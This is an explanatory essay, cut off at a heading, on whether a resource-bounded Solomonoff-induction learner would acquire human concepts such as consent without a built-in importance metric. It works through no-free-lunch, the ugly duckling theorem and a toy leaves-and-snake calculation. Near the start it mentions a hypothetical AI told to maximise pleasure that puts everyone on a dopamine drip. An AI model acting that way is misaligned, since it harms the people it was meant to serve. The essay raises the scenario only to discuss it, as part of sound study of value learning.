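# Can resource-bounded Solomonoff induction learn the concepts humans care about without a built-in importance metric?

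## The question and the ideas behind it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives short programs more starting weight than long ones, and discards programs that get the data wrong. No real machine can carry out the method in full. A resource-bounded learner is a version that a machine can run, with a fixed limit on computing time, memory or program length, and it has to leave most of the world unmodelled. Nothing in the method refers to anyone's goals or interests, so it is an open question whether the learner would pick up the concepts people care about, such as harm or consent, or spend its limited resources on other things.

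### The 2015 exchange

The question took this form in a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, under Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The essay argued against scenarios in which an AI with benevolent programming does something monstrous. In one of them, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thought that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable could not also be that obtuse. He traced the scenarios to the assumption that the AI reasons from rigid propositions and never doubts its conclusions. His alternative design, which he called swarm relaxation, resembles a neural network in that many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Loosemore (2014) had made the same case in *The Maverick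 Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, presented at an AI symposium at Stanford.

Loosemore held that minds which build concepts from many weak constraints will tend to arrive at the same concepts, so a machine's idea of forcing somebody to do something would match a person's even in odd cases. A respondent said this works only if the errors in the separate constraints are mostly independent, and had little confidence that they are.

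Elsewhere in the thread, a participant proposed training a conceptual map of the world first and adding goals or the ability to act only afterwards. If the map already contains something like "human" and "wellbeing", the goals can refer to them. A commenter called this sane and listed ways it might fail. Different learning systems might not converge on the same concepts, or people might be unable to understand the resulting concepts. The commenter thought this somewhat likely and probably the most important unknown. The commenter also thought it a little likely that a system would need goals before it could improve itself enough to build the map.

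The other worry was that human concepts may be efficient only for talking about what humans care about, and efficient because humans care about it. A "neutral" standard, such as the commenter's example of resource-bounded Solomonoff induction, would then learn those things very badly, for "no free lunch" reasons. The commenter found this "plausible but not too likely", because it should be possible to bootstrap an importance metric. An importance metric is a weighting that sets how much of a learner's resources each concept or prediction should get. Bootstrapping it means building it during learning, from little or nothing, instead of supplying it complete.

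The original argument consists only of a worry, stated in one sentence, and a reassurance in parentheses. It gives no derivation for either. To judge them, one needs to know what Solomonoff induction guarantees, which of those guarantees still hold with limited resources, and what "no free lunch" refers to.

### How Solomonoff induction works

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented the method in the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes it as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions.

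Solomonoff induction starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Programs and data are both strings of 0s and 1s. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by flipping coins, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1024. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. This weighting is called the universal prior. As data arrive, every program that fails to reproduce them is eliminated. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, and the prediction for the next bit is the weighted average of their predictions.

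In a toy case with only three programs, program A is 2 bits long and prints 1111…, program B is 4 bits long and prints 1010…, and program C is 5 bits long and prints 100100…. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 2 to 1.

| Data so far | Programs left | Prediction for the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C | 1 for certain |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 with probability 8/11 |
| 10 | B, C | 1 with probability 2/3 |
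| 100 | C | 1 for certain |

The true source in this run is C, the least favoured of the three, and the mixture needs the first three bits of data to identify it. Log loss scores each prediction in bits of surprise, with 0 bits for an outcome that had probability 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and 2 bits for 1/4. The losses in this run are 0, 1.87 and 1.58 bits, about 3.5 in total, and the mixture makes no errors after that. Program C's length, 5 bits, is an upper bound on the total loss, and the general guarantee has the same form.

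The full method uses all programs instead of just the three. M(x) is the combined weight of every program whose output begins with the string x. Given x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Random sources need no separate treatment, because a program can read extra coin flips as it runs. The coin-flipping picture and the mixture of probability distributions are equivalent up to a constant factor.

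Introductions to Solomonoff induction tend to understate how much the choice of machine matters. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two machines, which is a fixed number of bits, so it becomes negligible with enough data but can still matter with modest amounts. It is possible to design a universal machine on which "consent" takes three bits to specify, or one on which it takes three million, and both would be legitimate starting points for Solomonoff induction.

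### What the method guarantees

Suppose the data come from a process μ whose probabilities some program can compute, and write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest such program. Then for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The inequality holds exactly if M is defined as a mixture of processes with weights 2^(−K(μ)), and up to a constant factor under the coin-flip definition. It means that the mixture always assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true process assigns them. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true process's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is.

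A bound on the size of the errors follows. The squared error at each step is the square of the difference between M's probability for the next bit and μ's. For binary data, Pinsker's inequality bounds this error by half the expected gap in log loss at that step, measured in natural units (one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 natural units). Over the whole infinite sequence, the total expected squared error is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, or about 347 if the shortest program for the process is 1,000 bits long. Because this total is finite, the expected squared error shrinks to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

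This is a very strong result because it assumes only that some program can compute the world's probabilities, and the learner need not know which program. But the bound limits only the total error, so an error may still occur on the prediction that somebody most needed.

### Why no machine can run it

One could try to compute M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a total whenever its output matches x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one. Alan Turing's halting problem rules out a general test for which programs will eventually print x.

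No program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit the predictor rates as less likely. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance. Solomonoff induction learns every sequence that a program can generate, so it cannot be a computable predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, took this as known and measured the degree of uncomputability by placing several variants of M in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable.

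The construction of the contrary sequence works against every resource-bounded learner, so each one has some lawful regularities it will never learn. The dispute is over which regularities a resource-bounded learner will miss.

### Versions with a limit

The crudest way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to set a maximum program length ℓ and a maximum running time, and mix only the programs that fit within both. This is still infeasible in practice, because the number of strings of up to ℓ bits roughly doubles with each extra bit. At ℓ = 300, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, there are more than 10^90 strings, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

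Leonid Levin defined a smoother measure, Kt, that trades program length against running time. Each program that prints x is scored by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and Kt(x) is the lowest score. Adding one bit to a program raises its score as much as doubling its running time. Suppose the task is to reproduce 1,000 yes/no answers. A program that lists them needs about 1,000 bits and 1,000 steps, so it scores about 1,010. A general rule that fits into 50 bits scores lower as long as it finishes within 2^960 steps. Kt can therefore favor programs that are far too slow for any actual computer to run. Levin also gave a search procedure that makes the same tradeoff by giving each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the available computing time.

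Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, applies a similar idea to a full probability distribution, whereas Kt scores single strings. A program's weight falls with its length and also halves whenever its running time doubles. Slow programs then contribute so little that one can stop the calculation early and know the size of the remaining error. The speed prior is therefore computable, unlike M, but calculating it to a useful precision still takes an extremely large amount of computation.

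A bounded mixture keeps a weaker form of the guarantee. Its total log loss is at most ℓ bits worse than that of any program in the mixture, where ℓ is that program's length. So it does nearly as well as the best program within the limits, judged on the whole stream of data with every bit counting the same. If the limits exclude the process that generates the data, the mixture is no longer guaranteed to converge on the truth.

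Levin's search divides the learner's budget, meaning its total modelling resources, among programs according to their length alone. Cut-offs and the speed prior use length and running time. None of these methods takes anyone's goals or interests into account. A neutral learner is one whose prior and score both ignore them. One could say that a neutral learner already has an importance metric, which weights all bits of data equally and strongly favours some programs over others, but this metric doesn't track what people care about.

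### How large the space of concepts is

A concept here is a rule or internal variable that groups cases and that a learner uses repeatedly to make predictions. The easiest kind to count is a rule over cases that differ in a few yes/no attributes.

If we describe an object by whether it is edible, alive, owned by somebody else, and bigger than a fist, these four attributes give 2^4 = 16 kinds of object. A rule includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 rules. One of them is "edible and not somebody else's", which people use to decide what to eat. It is a human-relevant concept, meaning one that people use because it bears on something they care about. Nearly all the others are like "alive and small, or inedible and owned, but not both", which no language has a word for.

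In general, n attributes allow 2^(2^n) rules. Five attributes give about 4.3 billion, and ten give 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. No learner can examine that many rules one at a time, and neither people nor machines will ever have enough experience to narrow them down by elimination alone. Each newly labelled kind of object eliminates exactly half of the remaining rules. After labels for 12 of the 16 kinds in the small example, 16 rules still fit perfectly. For each of the four unlabelled kinds, 8 of those rules include it and 8 exclude it, so a majority vote among the rules cannot classify any of them.

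A learner can't work out the remaining four from the labels alone, so it must favour some rules over others before it sees any labels. Solomonoff induction does this by program length, and psychologists are still working out how the human mind does it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The tie among the remaining rules is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and extended to optimisation with William Macready a year later. According to the theorem, no learner beats any other on cases outside the training data when accuracy is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. In the example with four unlabelled kinds, a learner that always guesses "in", one that flips a coin and one that uses the most refined statistics available will each get two of the four right on average, if the average gives all 16 surviving rules equal weight.

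Giving every rule equal weight is a large assumption. Almost every rule in the space is patternless, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the full table of its answers. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one rule in a thousand can have one more than ten bits shorter than its table. Averaging uniformly therefore assumes that the world is almost certainly noise throughout, in which case neither people nor machines could learn anything.

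Solomonoff induction abandons the uniform average from the start by weighting programs by length. Whether this counts as a justified preference for simplicity is in dispute. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), an article in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that the method cannot justify Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. It argues that the apparent notion of simplicity is really a specific inductive assumption, "effectiveness", which is roughly the assumption that the data have a computable source. That seems right about the logic, and it also explains why the no-free-lunch theorem does not threaten the method. The learner's guarantee depends on an assumption about the world, and it holds if the world satisfies that assumption.

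So the 2015 commenter either did not mean the theorem literally or was wrong to, and the scare quotes around "no free lunch" suggest a looser meaning. The looser idea is that resources used to model one thing are not available for another, and there is no particular reason to expect a learner that divides them without regard to human interests to favour those interests. This does not follow from Wolpert's theorem. It needs its own argument about how much human-relevant concepts improve a learner's predictions in the actual world.

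### Three ways to fail

"Learning horribly the things we care about" could describe at least three different outcomes, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

The learner may predict badly on the things that matter to people. For example, it might forecast the weather and traffic in fine detail but do little better than chance at predicting whether somebody will feel betrayed. This is easy to test by recording the predictions that matter to people and scoring them separately.

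The learner may also predict well without having an internal variable for the concept. A program that tracked every particle in a street could forecast where the chairs outside a café will be without representing a chair. Unlimited Solomonoff induction may well end up with such a program, if the laws of physics plus a starting state make the shortest program for the data. A resource-bounded learner cannot run such a simulation, so it has to work with coarser units. This limit may help it learn human concepts. People also talk about chairs instead of molecules because they cannot keep track of the molecules, though a learner could settle on units that are coarse in a quite different way from the human ones.

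The learner may also have a variable for the concept that nobody can find. To refer to the learner's version of "giving people a choice", as opposed to "forcing them", someone has to pick it out from an enormous number of other variables, many of which agree with it on every example that comes to mind. One suggestion in the 2015 discussion was to have people label examples and then take the simplest concept that agrees with, say, 90% of the labels. But if every cat in the examples is a tabby, "cat" and "tabby cat" fit the labels equally well.

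Asking better questions helps up to a point. If the candidate rules are spread evenly enough that each question can split the remaining ones in half, 16 answers are enough to single out one rule among 65,536. But if the candidates are one rule and its near-copies, each of which differs from it on a single case, each question eliminates at most one copy. Programs have this problem because for any rule that a program can express, another program expresses the same rule with one exception. Exceptions take extra bits, so a preference for short programs counts against them, but it is unclear how reliably that preference picks out the right rule.

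The commenter listed people's inability to understand a machine's concepts separately, under convergence, and treated it as the more serious unknown. The remark about neutral learners concerned what they would learn in the first place, so it is best read as a claim about bad prediction or a missing variable. A neutral learner could avoid both problems and its users could still have trouble finding the concept.

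## The case that a neutral learner will miss what matters

The 2015 worry applies to learners with limited computation, not to unlimited Solomonoff induction. The unlimited method's total error is finite whatever the data contain. If the data include snakes and the leaves they lie on, it will eventually predict both as well as any program could, without being told which is dangerous. Learning about leaves takes nothing away from learning about snakes. A real machine has limited computation, so learning about leaves leaves less of it for learning about snakes.

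### What a limit does to the guarantee

The guarantee holds because the process that generates the data has positive weight in the mixture. A limit on program length or running time sets the weight of every program beyond the limit to zero. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an online essay about induction with limited resources, treats a time limit as a restriction to programs that are sure to finish in time, and notes that the true program may not be among them. Exclusion is permanent, because evidence changes a hypothesis's weight by multiplying it, so a weight of zero stays at zero. As Muhlstein (2020) points out in *The Relativity of Induction*, a model that wrongly starts a hypothesis at zero probability can never correct the mistake, no matter how many observations it makes.

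A bounded mixture keeps a weaker guarantee, but that guarantee gives little assurance that the mixture will learn to predict the snake, because a bit of surprise about a leaf counts the same as a bit of surprise about a snake.

The effect is severe because each program in the mixture has to predict the whole stream. Suppose a learner watches video of a garden, and its resource limits allow a program that models the leaves well or one that models the snake well, but not one that does both. If the leaf program saves 100 more bits per frame than the snake program, each frame multiplies the odds in its favour by 2^100. Even if the snake program were 100 bits shorter, a single frame would cancel that advantage, and more video of the same garden would put the leaf program further ahead. The mixture's forecasts about the snake would then come almost entirely from a program that has no model of snakes.

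A commenter under *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* drew the same contrast. The full method has unlimited modelling resources, so it can learn every property of its data, relevant or not. A limited version that uses its resources on irrelevant properties gets worse at predicting the relevant ones.

### Leaves and a snake

A small calculation shows how this competition for resources works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are imaginary. A learner has a budget of C units of capacity and divides it among the things it might model, with c_i units for thing i. Perfect modelling of thing i would save a_i bits of log loss per frame of video, and w_i is the weight that an importance metric gives to those bits. The learner chooses the c_i to maximise

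Σ w_i · a_i · (1 − e^(−c_i/10)), subject to Σ c_i = C.

The term in brackets is the share of the possible saving that c_i units achieve. The first ten units achieve about 63% of the possible saving, and each further ten achieve about 63% of what remains.

Leaves fill the picture and move all the time, so for them a = 100 bits per frame. For the snake, a = 0.05 bits per frame, which is about the average information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the answer is yes in only one frame out of 180. A learner that always expects no snake is rarely wrong. The danger the snake poses to the person in the garden doesn't affect a.

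A neutral learner sets both weights to 1. The first capacity it allocates to the leaves saves bits at a rate of 10 per unit, compared with 0.005 for the snake. The rate for the leaves falls as the easy savings run out, but even with the whole budget of 60 units on the leaves, it is still 10·e^(−6), or about 0.025, five times the rate for the snake. The learner therefore allocates no capacity to the snake. It would do so only if the budget exceeded 10·ln 2000 ≈ 76 units, where the rate for the leaves falls to 0.005.

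Weighting the snake's bits by 10,000 makes them count as 500 per frame instead of 0.05. The best split of a 60-unit budget then gives about 38 units to the snake and 22 to the leaves, a difference of 10·ln 5 ≈ 16 units.

| Budget | Weight on the snake | Units for leaves | Units for the snake | Bits saved on leaves per frame | Share of the snake's 0.05 bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 99.8 | 0% |
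| 100 | 1 | 88 | 12 | 100.0 | 70% |
| 152 | 1 | 114 | 38 | 100.0 | 98% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 22 | 38 | 88.9 | 98% |

Compared with the neutral learner, the weighted learner loses about 11 bits per frame on leaves and gains less than a twentieth of a bit on the snake. Its total log loss is much higher, so a neutral learner that reached this allocation would move away from it. The neutral learner needs a budget of 152 to model the snake equally well.

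The objection therefore depends on the learner's budget being small. Past 76 units, half of every extra unit goes to the snake, so a learner with a large enough budget models both the snake and the leaves and has little use for an importance metric. The budget needed grows with the number of other things to model. If the garden holds ten things as rich as the leaves (grass, clouds, ripples on a pond and so on), each takes 76 units before the snake gets any, and the threshold rises to 760. The threshold also depends on how quickly the returns fall. If the share saved were 1 − 1/(1 + c/10), which approaches 100% more slowly, the threshold with leaves alone would be about 437 units.

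Some of the example's other assumptions favour the objection. If a learner with 60 units had only leaves and the snake to model, it would assign some units to the snake as soon as the snake was worth more than a quarter of a bit per frame, and a snake that makes people scream and run might well be worth that much. The formula also adds the two savings separately, so capacity used for leaves doesn't help model the snake. In practice, a model of leaves that handles edges, shadows and movement would help with snakes too. If a tenth of each unit used for leaves also counted towards the snake, a learner with all 60 units on leaves would save 45% of the snake's bits.

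So the objection is weak for things that are common and easy to see. A learner with a modest budget will probably learn a concept like "chair" or "person" just because it helps compress the data. The objection is much stronger for distinctions that barely show in the data. A video of somebody signing a contract freely may differ only slightly from one of the same person signing because of a threat the day before. Whether the person consented may matter more than anything else in the scene, but representing it saves almost no bits until the consequences appear.

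*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* lists two main ways humans cope with too much data. They accept models that get some of the past wrong, and they ignore most of the data and try to predict only the important parts. A neutral learner can also accept imperfect models, but it has no way to pick out the important parts.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In the garden example, somebody has already divided the scene into leaves and a snake. A learner has to find such groups itself, and by Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, published in the 1960s, it cannot do so if it treats all possible groupings alike. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, if every property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

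Take a large white swan, a small white swan and a small grey duckling. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each bird, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same birds. With two possibilities for each bird, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

| Example of the predicate | Large swan | Small swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is green | no | no | no |
| is large | yes | no | no |
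| is small and white | no | yes | no |
| is grey | no | no | yes |
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is large or grey | yes | no | yes |
| is small | no | yes | yes |
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair shares exactly two of the eight predicates, which is the theorem's result for three objects. One of the two is always "is a bird". The other is "is white" for the two swans, "is large or grey" for the large swan and the duckling, and "is small" for the small swan and the duckling.

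The general proof works the same way. With n objects there are 2^n predicates. A predicate that is true of two particular objects has "yes" in both their columns and can have either answer in the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such predicates. This number is the same whichever two objects we compare. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance as the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If every predicate counts as a property, resemblance in a finite world is 1/3 for every pair. Such a measure can't produce categories, because it provides no basis for grouping two objects together and leaving out a third.

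Which predicates are compounds depends on the vocabulary one starts from, so we can't dismiss "is large or grey" as a mere compound of two real properties. Someone could start from "white" and "matched", where a bird is matched if it is both large and white or neither. "Large" would then be the compound, meaning "both white and matched, or neither". The duckling has nothing in common with the large swan if we compare the birds on "white" and "large", but nothing in common with the small swan if we compare them on "white" and "matched".

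Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, put his theorem in the same class as a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and traced both to logic and language. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not settle which word to apply to emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

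Philosophers have tried to avoid this result by counting only a short list of properties as genuine. Blumson shows that several such lists fail. If we count only properties that something actually has, every pair still scores 1/3. If we count only the most specific properties, each object has a single property that nothing else shares, so every pair scores zero. David Armstrong's influential theory accepts "and" combinations of properties when something has both, but rejects "or" and "not" combinations. This implies that nothing has more than one property, so every pair again scores zero.

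Blumson's own solution is to give some properties more weight than others. A short list of properties is a special case in which those on the list have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Any method of deriving categories from a set of objects must at some point weight properties unequally.

Solomonoff induction does have unequal weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each predicate as a program that outputs a set of objects. A program of length ℓ gets the weight e^(−βℓ), where β controls how strongly length counts. At β = 0 all programs count equally and the ugly duckling result returns. At β = ln 2 the weight is 2^(−ℓ), which is the universal prior. As β grows without limit, only the shortest program matters. If "is white" takes 3 bits and "is large or grey" takes 6, the universal prior gives "is white" eight times the weight, and the two swans come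 out more alike than the large swan and the duckling.

The theorem therefore cannot by itself show that a neutral learner has no categories. The learner has the categories that short programs pick out, and Muhlstein proves that the relative weights of any finite set of hypotheses depend entirely on the choice of description language. In some language, "is large or grey" takes 3 bits and "is white" takes 6, and a bounded learner may never process enough data to overcome such a choice. For the objection to hold, the weights from program length must also differ from the weights people use, and the theorem gives no reason to think they differ in any particular case.

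### Importance and interest

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) gave a reason to expect a difference. He went through the same counting argument and then considered the natural fix, which is to compare the overall importance of the shared properties instead of their number. He did not think this would give a stable measure because importance, he wrote, is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with every shift of context and interest.

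Goodman gives the example of bags at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice their shape, colour and make, while the pilot is more concerned with their weight, and a passenger with who owns them and where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The two colourless ones look most alike, but one holds water and the other holds hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

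A neutral learner that watched the glasses through a camera would group them by colour, because the dye changes every pixel inside the glass and swapping water for acid changes hardly any. If the video also showed people drinking, distinguishing water from acid would save some bits, but how many would depend on how often anyone drank the acid, while a thirsty person cares about the difference even if nobody ever has.

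Goodman made the related point that saying the future will resemble the past doesn't help us predict it until we specify in what respect. If the measurements so far lie on a straight line, a next point on the line would resemble them, but so would any other point, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones. Goodman suspected that people's habits of prediction set their standards of similarity, rather than the reverse. In Solomonoff induction, the universal machine sets the standard, since it determines which curve has the shortest program.

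*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) disputes Goodman's wider conclusion that similarity is useless for philosophy and science. Drawing on later theories by Amos Tversky and Peter Gärdenfors, it argues that his critique contains valuable insights but does not justify dismissing similarity. The objection to neutral learners depends only on his claim about importance, not on this wider conclusion.

Some philosophers pose a more serious challenge by denying that the weights depend on interests. On David Lewis's view, as Blumson describes it, the weights measure how natural a property is, which is an objective matter. If Lewis is right, a learner might find the correct weights by studying the world without consulting anybody's goals, which it couldn't do if Goodman is right. Blumson works out the logic that such weights should obey but doesn't choose between the two views.

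*The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) goes further than Goodman. It holds that concepts of knowledge must merge with evaluation, and that the mind represents the world in symbols that carry both a message and an estimate of value. On that view, a neutral learner could not have human concepts even in principle. But the article also grants that science has in practice followed a single course, without arbitrary choices, and tries to explain why. Science would probably have varied more if its concepts depended heavily on values that change from one occasion to the next.

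Goodman's argument is also a problem for building in an importance metric. If importance changes with every shift of interest, no fixed list of weights will be right for long. A learner with a permanent weight of 10,000 on snakes would be no better than a neutral one at sorting the three glasses for a thirsty person. It would need weights that change with the person and the occasion, which are harder to supply in advance.

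### Who chooses the filter

In the April 2015 LessWrong post *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred imagined running a cut-down Solomonoff induction on the largest supercomputer of the day, with 50 years of stock prices as data. It would try a great many programs and run out of time before finding a useful one that reproduced the prices exactly. Methods that do work on such data discard some of it by smoothing and filtering out noise, and they settle for approximate models.

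Manfred wanted a version of these methods that works for the same reasons as Solomonoff induction, and made two suggestions. One was to turn an approximate model into an exact one by adding a list of corrections. If the model gets a proportion P of N bits wrong, and the data is split into chunks of L bits, he estimated that the list needs at most (N/L)·log(P·L) + N·P·log(L) bits. For a model that gets 1% of a million bits wrong, with chunks of 1,000 bits, the corrections take up about 103,000 bits. The model and corrections together are then shorter than the raw data as long as the model is shorter than about 897,000 bits.

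That method allows imperfect models, but it penalizes them for how many bits they get wrong, regardless of which ones. A model whose errors all fall on the snake is penalized no more than one with the same number of errors scattered among the leaves.

His other suggestion was to apply induction to processed data, for example after smoothing it or removing the parts that are hard to predict. The commenter jacob_cannell replied that machine learning already had methods of this general kind, and that in practice trying to predict everything tends to waste a lot of computation on features of little use for the task. He preferred supervised learning where it was applicable. In supervised learning, people provide the correct answers for a set of examples, which concentrates the learner's limited capacity on the features that matter. Cannell was drawing on the practice of the time and gave no figures.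 Later experiments on learners with limited capacity test the point more directly.

Manfred answered that this was why the processing step mattered. Solomonoff induction predicts any computable function of the data well, and a noise filter is a computable function. This is true of the unlimited method. A good filter would help a limited learner a great deal. If it blanked out the leaves in the garden, all 60 units would be left for the snake, and the learner would save nearly all of the snake's 0.05 bits.

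But somebody or something has to choose that filter over one that blanks out the snake. Blanking out the leaves has the same effect in the formula as giving them a weight of zero, so the filter is an importance metric.

Manfred's post suggests filters that make the models more accurate. Accuracy alone can't be the standard, because a filter that replaces all the data with zeros allows perfect predictions. Requiring the filter to keep as much predictable information as possible would, in the garden, keep the leaves. A rule that removes whatever is hard to predict might even remove the snake first, since an animal's movements are often harder to predict than those of a branch in the wind.

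If a person chooses the filter, that person supplies the importance metric. Cannell's preference for supervised learning has much the same effect, since people decide what to label. If the learner chooses the filter, it is bootstrapping and needs some standard other than the number of bits saved. Manfred's own ideal was not neutral, because he wanted to weigh the time and energy a prediction takes against the expected utility of its accuracy, and utility depends on somebody's goals. His reply therefore doesn't answer the objection to a neutral learner, but it does show where an importance metric could enter.

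### Is it really a "no free lunch" argument?

The no-free-lunch theorem has little to do with the example of leaves and snakes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every learner has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on new cases, where k is the number of possible labels, so the rate is one half for yes-or-no labels.

Expected error does not depend on capacity in this result, so it is the same for a learner with 60 units as for one with 60 million. In the garden, however, a larger budget lets the learner include the snake in its model.

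Under the theorem's assumption, an importance metric makes no difference either. Suppose a mistake about a snake counts 10,000 times as much as a mistake about a leaf. Each guess about a new snake is still right half the time, so every learner has the same weighted error. The theorem therefore can't support the objection that a neutral learner does worse than one with an importance metric.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem also excludes the ability to reproduce a training set from the comparison. But a learner that has used all its capacity to model leaves would fail to predict the snake even in circumstances it has met a hundred times, because it has no room left to model them.

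A simplicity prior does not use the theorem's uniform average anyway, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) treats that average as an artificial case. In the average's defence, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports an argument by Wolpert that for any two learners, as many priors favour one as favour the other. The paper suggests asking in reply why we should postulate any distribution over learning problems at all, but that question is as awkward for a simplicity prior as for a uniform one. Wolpert's argument would not rescue the objection in any case, because counting possible priors does not establish whether leaves offer more bits than snakes in this world.

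The objection is stronger in the looser sense of the phrase, as an argument about how the learner allocates its capacity. It then depends on three conditions. The first is that the learner's budget is small compared with what there is to predict, which is true of any machine that observes the world at large. The second is that modeling the things people care about saves few bits for the capacity it takes up, and the third is that the learner's models of everything else help little with modeling those things. The garden example assumed the last two, and a defender of neutral learners can dispute either.

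## The case that the structure of the world is enough

A defender of neutral learners can reply that the things people care about are connected to everything else a learner has to predict. A dog, for example, leaves traces in camera images, sound recordings and what the neighbours say. A learner with limited memory does better to store what those traces have in common once rather than three times. On this view, regularities in the world determine which concepts are good, and any efficient predictor will use them whatever its goals. Agent theorists often call this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

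### What a simplicity prior gains

This view can hold only in a world where some learners do better than others, and none does under the uniform average used in the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, replaces that average with the universal prior, rescaled to behave like an ordinary probability. Their proposition is that some learner then gets, on average, fewer than half of its yes-or-no answers wrong.

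The proof uses a crude learner, which sees the correct label, 1 or 0, for all but a fixed number of the n-bit strings and has to guess the others. If every label it has seen is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it gives them all the same label, whichever is right at least half the time on average. The rule "always 1" has a short program whatever n is, so its weight stays above some fixed value. A rule that gives 1 for every labelled string and 0 for one of the others needs a program that specifies where the 0 comes, so its weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. Therefore, when all the labels seen are 1, another 1 is more likely than a 0, and the learner does slightly better than chance.

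The gain can be tiny. If "always 1" has a weight of 1/1,000, the expected error rate falls from 50% to about 49.95%. Lattimore and Hutter call their free lunch "possibly small" and the proposition "extremely weak". They also point out that some unequal weightings give no free lunch, because their symmetry leaves every learner with the same average error rate.

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest complete labelling that agrees with the labels it has seen. Suppose there are n cases, the learner sees labels for a small fraction θ of them, and the true rule takes K bits to describe. Then the error rate on the remaining cases is at most about

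2K / (nθ).

For a 500-bit rule, a million cases and labels for a tenth of them, that comes to 1%. The full bound also contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each for a natural choice of machine, and these could add another percentage point or so. The learner also needs a good spread of examples. In Lattimore and Hutter's illustration, the cases are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the right label is the first bit. A learner given labels for only the first eight strings sees only 0s, concludes "always 0", and gets the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples at random prevents this. No program can carry out the method exactly, because it requires finding the simplest labelling.

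Both results treat all errors alike. Lattimore and Hutter mention the objection that one kind of mistake may be worse than another, but then consider only the error rate. If snakes appear in one frame out of 180, a learner could miss every snake and still keep its error rate below 1%.

### Real data compress

A preference for simple rules would not help if real data were as patternless as the uniform average assumes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove a version of the theorem in which labels are assigned uniformly at random, and almost certainly no classifier can save many more bits on those labels than it takes to describe the classifier. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save at most about 0.01 bits per label, compared with the 1 bit per label needed when guessing.

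To measure how far real labels compress, they then trained neural networks on a range of datasets and added up the bits needed to store the compressed network, the code to unpack it and the corrections for its errors. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. This held for tables of data and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories. Random labels would be astronomically unlikely to compress this much.

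The structure also seems to carry over between subjects. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel for each entry, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

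This is good evidence against the uniform average as a description of the data people work with, but weaker evidence about concepts. The CIFAR categories are things like cats and trucks, and people supplied the labels. The compression shows that these categories can be described briefly to a learner that already has the pictures, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach them. It doesn't show that an untaught learner would sort the pictures the same way, since a rule like "more blue in the top half than in the bottom half" also has a short description, probably shorter than that of "cat".

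### Natural latents

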